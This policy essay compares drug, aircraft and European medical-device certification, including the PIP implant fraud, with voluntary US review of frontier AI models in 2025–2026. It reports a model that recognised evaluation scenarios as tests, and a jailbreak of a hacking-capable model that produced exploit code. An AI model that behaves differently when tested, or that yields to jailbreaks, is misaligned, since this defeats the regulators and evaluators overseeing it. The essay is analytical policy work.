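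Enforcement would require people and information that governments do not yet have. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers disclosed little about their models and sometimes did not document their own tests. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

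They conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk, but not that approval regulation is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules on AI could teach regulators what a licence should require. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), suggested that governments could try parts of such a system without committing to all of it, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than other rules. The later paper acknowledges that, under this gradual approach, a severe enough disaster might leave no good opportunity to apply what regulators had learned.

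### A licence modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and offers a detailed design. It takes its main model from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will develop and agrees on security measures. It may not start without the regulator's authorisation.
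2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

The requirements and experiments would resemble a safety case in which the regulator chooses the claims the developer must prove. The proposal also answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. The early gate addresses theft, because the regulator could require good security before there was a model to steal. The conditions on deployment would limit what a developer could change without permission, though they would be hard to enforce against others if the developer published the weights.

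The design does not solve the problem of unknown risks. *Certified Safe* itself says that writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each are major challenges. Aircraft engineers can write such a list much more easily because they understand the physics of flight and have investigated crashes for a century.

The proposal relies heavily on the FAA's safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and it did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. A regulator that depends on the developer's expertise could make the same mistake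 with an AI model, and it would have fewer engineers able to catch it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Carpenter and Ezell's paper and *Certified Safe* were both written while President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Governments have since gained other sources of information through voluntary testing by CAISI and reporting duties in California and the European Union, but a federal licensing body would have to start without the reporting system it was expected to build on in both papers.

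The premise that a regulator could easily identify the dangerous models has also weakened. *Certified Safe* would select them by the computing power used in training, with a threshold such as 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to the best American models on many reasoning tests but was trained with computing power far below that threshold. Like other "reasoning" models, it gained much of its ability from extra training late in development and from working longer on each answer. DeepSeek also published the weights, so an American licence could not have controlled who used them. The number of companies at the frontier is still small, however.

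Developers now have more specific tests for some dangers, such as whether a model helps a novice with the steps of making a biological weapon. This brings those dangers somewhat closer to the measurable risks that drug regulators deal with. But test results have also become harder to trust, because the worry that models might behave differently under test is no longer only theoretical. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised test scenarios as tests and said so. A regulator cannot be sure that good results from such a model predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

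Developers also increasingly rely on unreleased models, including for research on the next generation. An AI licence that applied only at public release would leave this internal use unexamined, as the 1938 law did with the pills Merrell sent to a thousand doctors. The FDA's veto applies when a company wants to sell a drug, but since 1962 the agency has also controlled what happens before that.

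## Private certifiers: notified bodies and European medical devices

Breast implants and pacemakers need a licence before they can be sold in the European Union, as new drugs do in the United States. The licence is a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Ordinarily, no government official reads the manufacturer's file or approves the product.

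### From technical file to CE mark

EU law sets general requirements for medical devices. For example, the maker must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The maker assembles a technical file covering the device, its materials and manufacture, the known risks, the tests and the clinical evidence. For the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, the maker itself then certifies the product.

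For riskier devices, the maker takes its file to a notified body. The body audits the maker's quality system, the procedures that control design, purchasing, production and final inspection. For the highest-risk class, which includes breast implants, it also examines the product's design. If the body is satisfied, it issues certificates. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it in all 27 member states.

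National authorities designate notified bodies, decide which products each may certify, check their independence and scientific expertise, and can withdraw a designation. They also police devices already on sale. If a notified body finds that a certified device does not comply, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the maker corrects the problem, and it must report any such step to its national authority.

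As with drug approval, a device stays off the market if the certifier has not responded or the evidence is inconclusive. But a device maker, unlike a drug company applying to the FDA, can look for another notified body, so a strict one may lose customers. Defenders can answer that a careless certifier risks its reputation and its designation, and that governments would struggle to hire specialists in everything from heart valves to X-ray machines.

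### How PIP hid its gel

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest-risk class, so TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it nineteen days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

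The certified design used a medical silicone gel from a supplier called Nusil. By then PIP had spent more than a year filling many of its implants with a different gel, which it made from industrial silicone. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002.

PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records. When employees learned that an audit was coming, they hid the gel itself, and they always had time because TÜV announced its visits. TÜV checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

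However, PIP did not falsify its records of the approved gel, which showed that purchases fell sharply in 2002. The company bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. An auditor who compared gel purchases with the number of implants would have seen that something was wrong, and a call to Nusil would have confirmed it.

French government inspectors also missed chances. In 2001 they found many deviations at PIP, accepted the company's answers and clean test samples, and scheduled no further inspections in the following years. According to the French medicines agency (ANSM 2020), the notified body carried out the regulatory checks after that. The private certificate may have made a public inspection seem less necessary.

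The fraud came to light because implants ruptured. Doctors reported 5 ruptures to the agency in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 32 in 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'AFSSAPS doit parer aux attaques*. A surgeon raised the alarm, and the agency asked PIP for explanations but found its answers unsatisfactory, according to ANSM's *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013). The agency sent inspectors in mid-March 2010, and on the second day one of them found suspicious drums by chance. The agency suspended sales on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

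An estimated 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV*. Some accounts put the worldwide figure at 400,000. More than 18,000 French women had their implants removed. The implants tended to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, but the long-term harm seems to have been smaller than many women feared. In 2014 a scientific committee advising the European Commission found no convincing medical reason to remove intact PIP implants as a precaution.

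Doctors reported 212 ruptures in 2010 and about 300 in the first three months of 2011, after the scandal broke. Many earlier ruptures had probably gone unreported, so the low figures from 2007 to 2009 were weak evidence that the implants were safe.

An AI developer could deceive an assessor in a similar way, by submitting test results for one version of a model and releasing another. To catch this, the assessor would need to compare the tested model with the one in use, at a time the developer did not choose.

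### What the courts expected of TÜV

PIP had no money left, so thousands of women sued TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it two years later. TÜV had said that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

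Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV there for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, partly because they held that certification was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required.

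The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, reached three main conclusions:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the maker's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand.
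- Its role was to protect patients, but national law determined whether patients could claim compensation from it.

Several parties had argued that every investigative power in the directive was optional. The court agreed that certifiers needed some discretion, but reasoned that they could not do their job if they were free to ignore warning signs.

This rule is sensible for an honest maker, since testing every product and reading every invoice would be expensive. But a certifier that looks at less finds less evidence, and so has fewer duties. The outcome of the French cases therefore depended on what counted as evidence. The German courts worked on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. French judges could draw on the criminal investigation, which indicated that TÜV's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards.

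Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017. In France, the Cour de cassation overturned TÜV's acquittal in October 2018, and the lower courts then disagreed. Judges in Versailles sided with TÜV in January 2021. A month later, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a separate case. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in all, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the women had not proved they had the certified model. In May the appeal court in Paris also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006. TÜV objected that this contradicted both the EU ruling and the Versailles judgment, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP : le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*.

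TÜV made a reasonable defence before the Cour de cassation. It argued that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made several products and held stocks from earlier years. Professional standards called for audits by sampling unless there were signs of trouble. From 2002 to 2007, PIP's reported rupture rate was about 0.04 percent, in line with other makers, and doctors' reports did not go to notified bodies anyway.

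The court rejected this defence on 25 May 2023. It held that the absence of any gel purchases in 2004 was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary were at fault. It sent the rest of the case to Lyon because the Aix court had held the companies responsible for implants sold since April 2001, which was before the gel switch and the audit that should have revealed it.

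In a second ruling that day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation considered the subsidiary's relationship with its client, PIP. The auditors had played down the deviations they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP. The court also allowed women outside the EU to bring claims, reasoning that people there trust the CE mark too.

Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but here it took thirteen years from the discovery of the fraud to settle that TÜV was at fault. Another ruling from Aix, in February 2023, had already awarded 13 women between €7,000 and a little over €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). An AI certifier could face claims far larger than its assets or insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit might be a weaker incentive to be careful.

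### An experiment with paid auditors

One fraud is not enough to tell whether certifiers are generally too lenient with the companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm and send the report to the state regulator. Normally the factory picks the auditor and negotiates the fee, which is often too low to pay for proper measurements. The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they made these changes:

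1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a real audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of sites and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen numbers that would pass.

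Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Their operators presumably now expected the regulator to learn about serious violations.

Because factories entered the two groups at random, the new system almost certainly caused these improvements. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might do little if nobody checked their work. Smoke is easier to audit than a new implant or an AI model because an engineer can repeat a measurement and compare the results, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether the evidence for a design is good enough. Repeat checks would work best for the measurable parts of a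 certifier's job, such as confirming that a product contains the approved material.

TÜV Rheinland is also a large international firm with a reputation to lose, unlike many of Gujarat's auditors. Still, device makers in Europe choose and pay their certifiers, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. AI developers would do the same under several American bills that provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs).

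### The 2017 regulation and the shortage of certifiers

The EU replaced its medical devices directive with a stricter regulation in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit each maker unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. For some high-risk implants, a notified body must also send its assessment to a panel of independent experts, but it may depart from their advice if it gives reasons.

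The regulation also makes it harder to shop around. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before a decision, the body must inform the others. Unlike an American company that withdraws a GRAS notice, a device maker that withdraws its application may not sell the device.

But under the regulation, device makers still choose and pay their certifiers. Lawmakers tightened the certifiers' duties without changing their incentives, and the Gujarat results suggest that this leaves part of the problem unsolved.

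Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation, and national and EU experts examined each one. Only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. They had to certify new devices and reassess the many already on sale under the old law. Lawmakers have extended the transition several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. A 2023 extension lets many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

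Older products stay on sale while newer ones wait, as with the EPA's backlog of new chemicals. Private certification did not prevent the delay, although supporters often expect private firms to expand faster than a government agency. The firms can hire more quickly, but they still need the government's permission to certify, and stricter checks on their competence slow that approval. Frontier AI would probably face the same delay if a government required certificates before it had approved enough qualified assessors.

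In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. Under the proposal, certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead conduct periodic risk-based reviews. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) adds that makers could rely more on clinical data from equivalent devices and use non-clinical evidence more often to demonstrate safety.

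A few days earlier, the Commission had published separate draft rules for notified bodies. They would harmonise timelines and set requirements for price quotations and cost disclosure, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. Manufacturers would find it easier to plan and compare offers, but certifiers that compete on published prices and speed may also feel more pressure to assess devices less thoroughly.

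The PIP case suggests that ending five-year certificates may not reduce protection much. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system three times and issued a second design certificate in 2009, without discovering the gel. Unannounced visits and product tests are more likely to catch a fraud than another reading of the file. Wider use of data from equivalent devices is riskier, because a small difference in material or shape can change how an implant behaves in the body. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the simplification proposal before it can become law.

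### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows this system for AI that it classes as "high-risk", such as AI used to screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets public benefits. The Act also relies on the CE mark, but for most of these uses the developer may certify its own system through a procedure called internal control.

Under internal control, the developer checks that its quality system meets the legal requirements and that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too. It must also confirm that its design process and its monitoring after release match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the evidence before sale. This resembles a company's own GRAS conclusion, except that the law specifies the contents of the file and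 the authorities can find out that the system exists.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as employment, education and essential services | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and toys, where it affects safety and product law requires an outside assessment | Normally a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

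For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the private notified body.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards matter particularly for biometrics, where a developer that cannot follow a complete official standard must go to a notified body.

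The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network. A program that reads X-rays would normally still need a notified body's certificate under the medical device regulation, so the change would mainly spare its maker a second set of requirements.

The AI Act also addresses one of Carpenter and Ezell's main objections to copying drug approval, which is that products can change after certification. A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that it planned and documented in the first assessment, such as continued learning within set limits. Under internal control, the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, and does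 not require a notified body's certificate for those models.

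## Voluntary review of frontier AI models in the United States in 2026

No federal law requires an American developer to show a frontier model to anyone before release. The government has relied on agreements instead. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, test their models.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. California Insider quotes a company statement that this skill emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training. About a month later CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

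### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may:

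- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

An unsigned draft had asked for 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

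The order does not require the government to reach a decision on a model. A developer may release it on the planned date even if the reviewers have not finished or have found something they object to. The FDA's crop consultations work much the same way, except that the FDA ends them with a letter. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the order does not specify how much longer the public should wait.

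The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's designation (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complained that the agency uses "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about the secrecy, but the order attaches no duties to the designation. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

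One clause of the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only how officials may read that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers and creates no rights enforceable in court. A department could therefore use another legal power to stop a model without breaching the order, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

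### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

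Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

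The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way around its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tried the exploit on eight other models, and that all of them, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. More than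 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, which Reuters saw. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Politico, in a remark IAPP reprinted, that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the jailbreak when officials raised it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos.

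Anthropic gave the more detailed account of the jailbreak, and other researchers could check its comparison with other models. But the comparison would not address a concern about Chinese access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The government did not publish the letter or its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell which concern was decisive.

### The legal power behind the letter

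Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before. The second is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get its product.

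Such messages are called "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers, and does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

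It is also doubtful that the department can legally treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it told companies that remote access to software is not an export if the customer never receives the code or the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allows. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, which left a court less reason to settle the question.

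Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests to the model. The company says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

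*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, so a dispute over one jailbreak gave the government continuing leverage over models the company had not yet built.

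### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

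OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. It took part because it believed this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

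According to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would decide customer by customer who could use the model during the preview. Techopedia adds that Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. That would make the request much closer to an order, but the report is second-hand.

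CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the "green light" description in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

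The official was right about the law, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed the plan because officials asked, and launched once they were satisfied. It also knew that Anthropic's newest models had been offline for two weeks.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework, so outsiders expected to see the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

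Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use it. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because tests on an early version might not apply to the final one.

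The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap from a safety point of view, because nobody can switch off an open model after release, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The administration may have wanted to avoid putting American open models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, which a voluntary American framework would not cover.

There are fair reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but they do not justify hiding the procedure. If the hacking tests that determine the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign spies would learn what worries the NSA. Officials could still publish who decides, how long they take and how a company can object without revealing anything about the tests.

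Secrecy also favours companies that are already involved. The firms at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the rest of the industry does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune (2026). A smaller developer close to the frontier may not learn that its model qualifies until an official contacts it. In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

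Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Under the order, neither a developer nor the government has to disclose that a review took place or what it found, so a smooth launch is poor evidence about whether officials examined the model or asked for changes.

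### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump signed a further voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, company representatives met the "SI Force", a White House task force whose chairs include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding". By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control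 standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

Two people who work in auditing have criticised the accord for lacking rules about auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, calls the question of who checks the auditors a giant loophole. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from cheaper, less careful rivals. Both would probably gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the Gujarat experiment supports the case for rules on who chooses, pays and checks auditors.

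The accord is also weaker than European device certification. A notified body can keep a product off the market by withholding its certificate, whereas an AI company could receive a bad audit and release its model anyway. The EU took years to vet its notified bodies, but the AI companies had four weeks to hire auditors, so a company in a hurry will probably hire a firm it already knows.

### Is it a licence in all but name?

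The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when they can be released to the public. In its view, these steps amount to licensing only when taken together. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI understood them that way. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to one president holding this power in secret. It warns that officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democrats.

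The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, reached nearly the same conclusion. It calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an open one. A licensing agency has to work within a law Congress wrote, give technical reasons and hear objections. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence another company had supplied.

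Cato also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The events of June don't show this, because Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks and, if Reuters' source is right, had the government's approval. They show instead that cooperating before release does not protect a developer afterwards. A licence would give developers more protection. The FDA, for example, can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it must normally offer the company a hearing first.

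The government may also have treated Anthropic more harshly than it would have treated another company. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. But OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to delay its launch. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why Commerce acted so abruptly, but it can't explain the whole policy.

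The administration says that review is voluntary and that companies make their own decisions. When Trump signed the order, a White House spokeswoman called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Much of the record fits this description. Two companies had been sharing models with government testers since 2024, under presidents of both parties. They have good reasons to do so, because government experts may know about threats the companies have never seen, and a developer would rather learn of a dangerous flaw before launch than after. Anthropic wrote that several of its June promises built on work it was already doing. It also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

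Almost every developer of engineered crops consults the FDA voluntarily, and few people would call that a licence. Voluntary review of frontier AI models differs in what happens if a company ignores the regulator. To stop an unsafe crop, the FDA would need evidence and would have to seize the crop or go to court, whereas the Commerce Department took a model away from its users within hours by sending a letter.

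Under the default rule, a developer that has heard nothing from the government may legally release its model, so this is not licensing. In practice, however, OpenAI acted like a licence applicant in late June by holding back its general release until officials were satisfied. For eighteen days, the department had required an actual licence for Anthropic's foreign users. Two cases within a month do not establish a permanent system, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell how officials have treated models since. A developer's release of a covered model over an official's objection would be more informative, because if the developer faced no consequences, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as in name.

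### What a statute would add

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for clear rules. Gillibrand, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, requested, among other things, the standards for restricting a model, the legal basis, timelines for decisions and a way to appeal. The drug law of 1962 gives companies most of this:

| | New drugs since 1962 | Frontier models in 2026 |
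|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safe and effective, under a public law | Classified threshold; unpublished framework |
| Reasons | FDA must state its grounds for refusal | No duty to give any |
| Deadline | 180 days, though a late answer does not clear the drug | Up to 30 days of access; none for a restriction |
| Appeal | Hearing, then the courts | Private negotiation, or a lawsuit over export law |

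A published standard would probably have made the biggest difference in June, because governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. But the companies are writing a scale for their own products, and a government might reasonably weigh the same facts differently. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical features that concern it as a formal export control, so that every developer would know them in advance.

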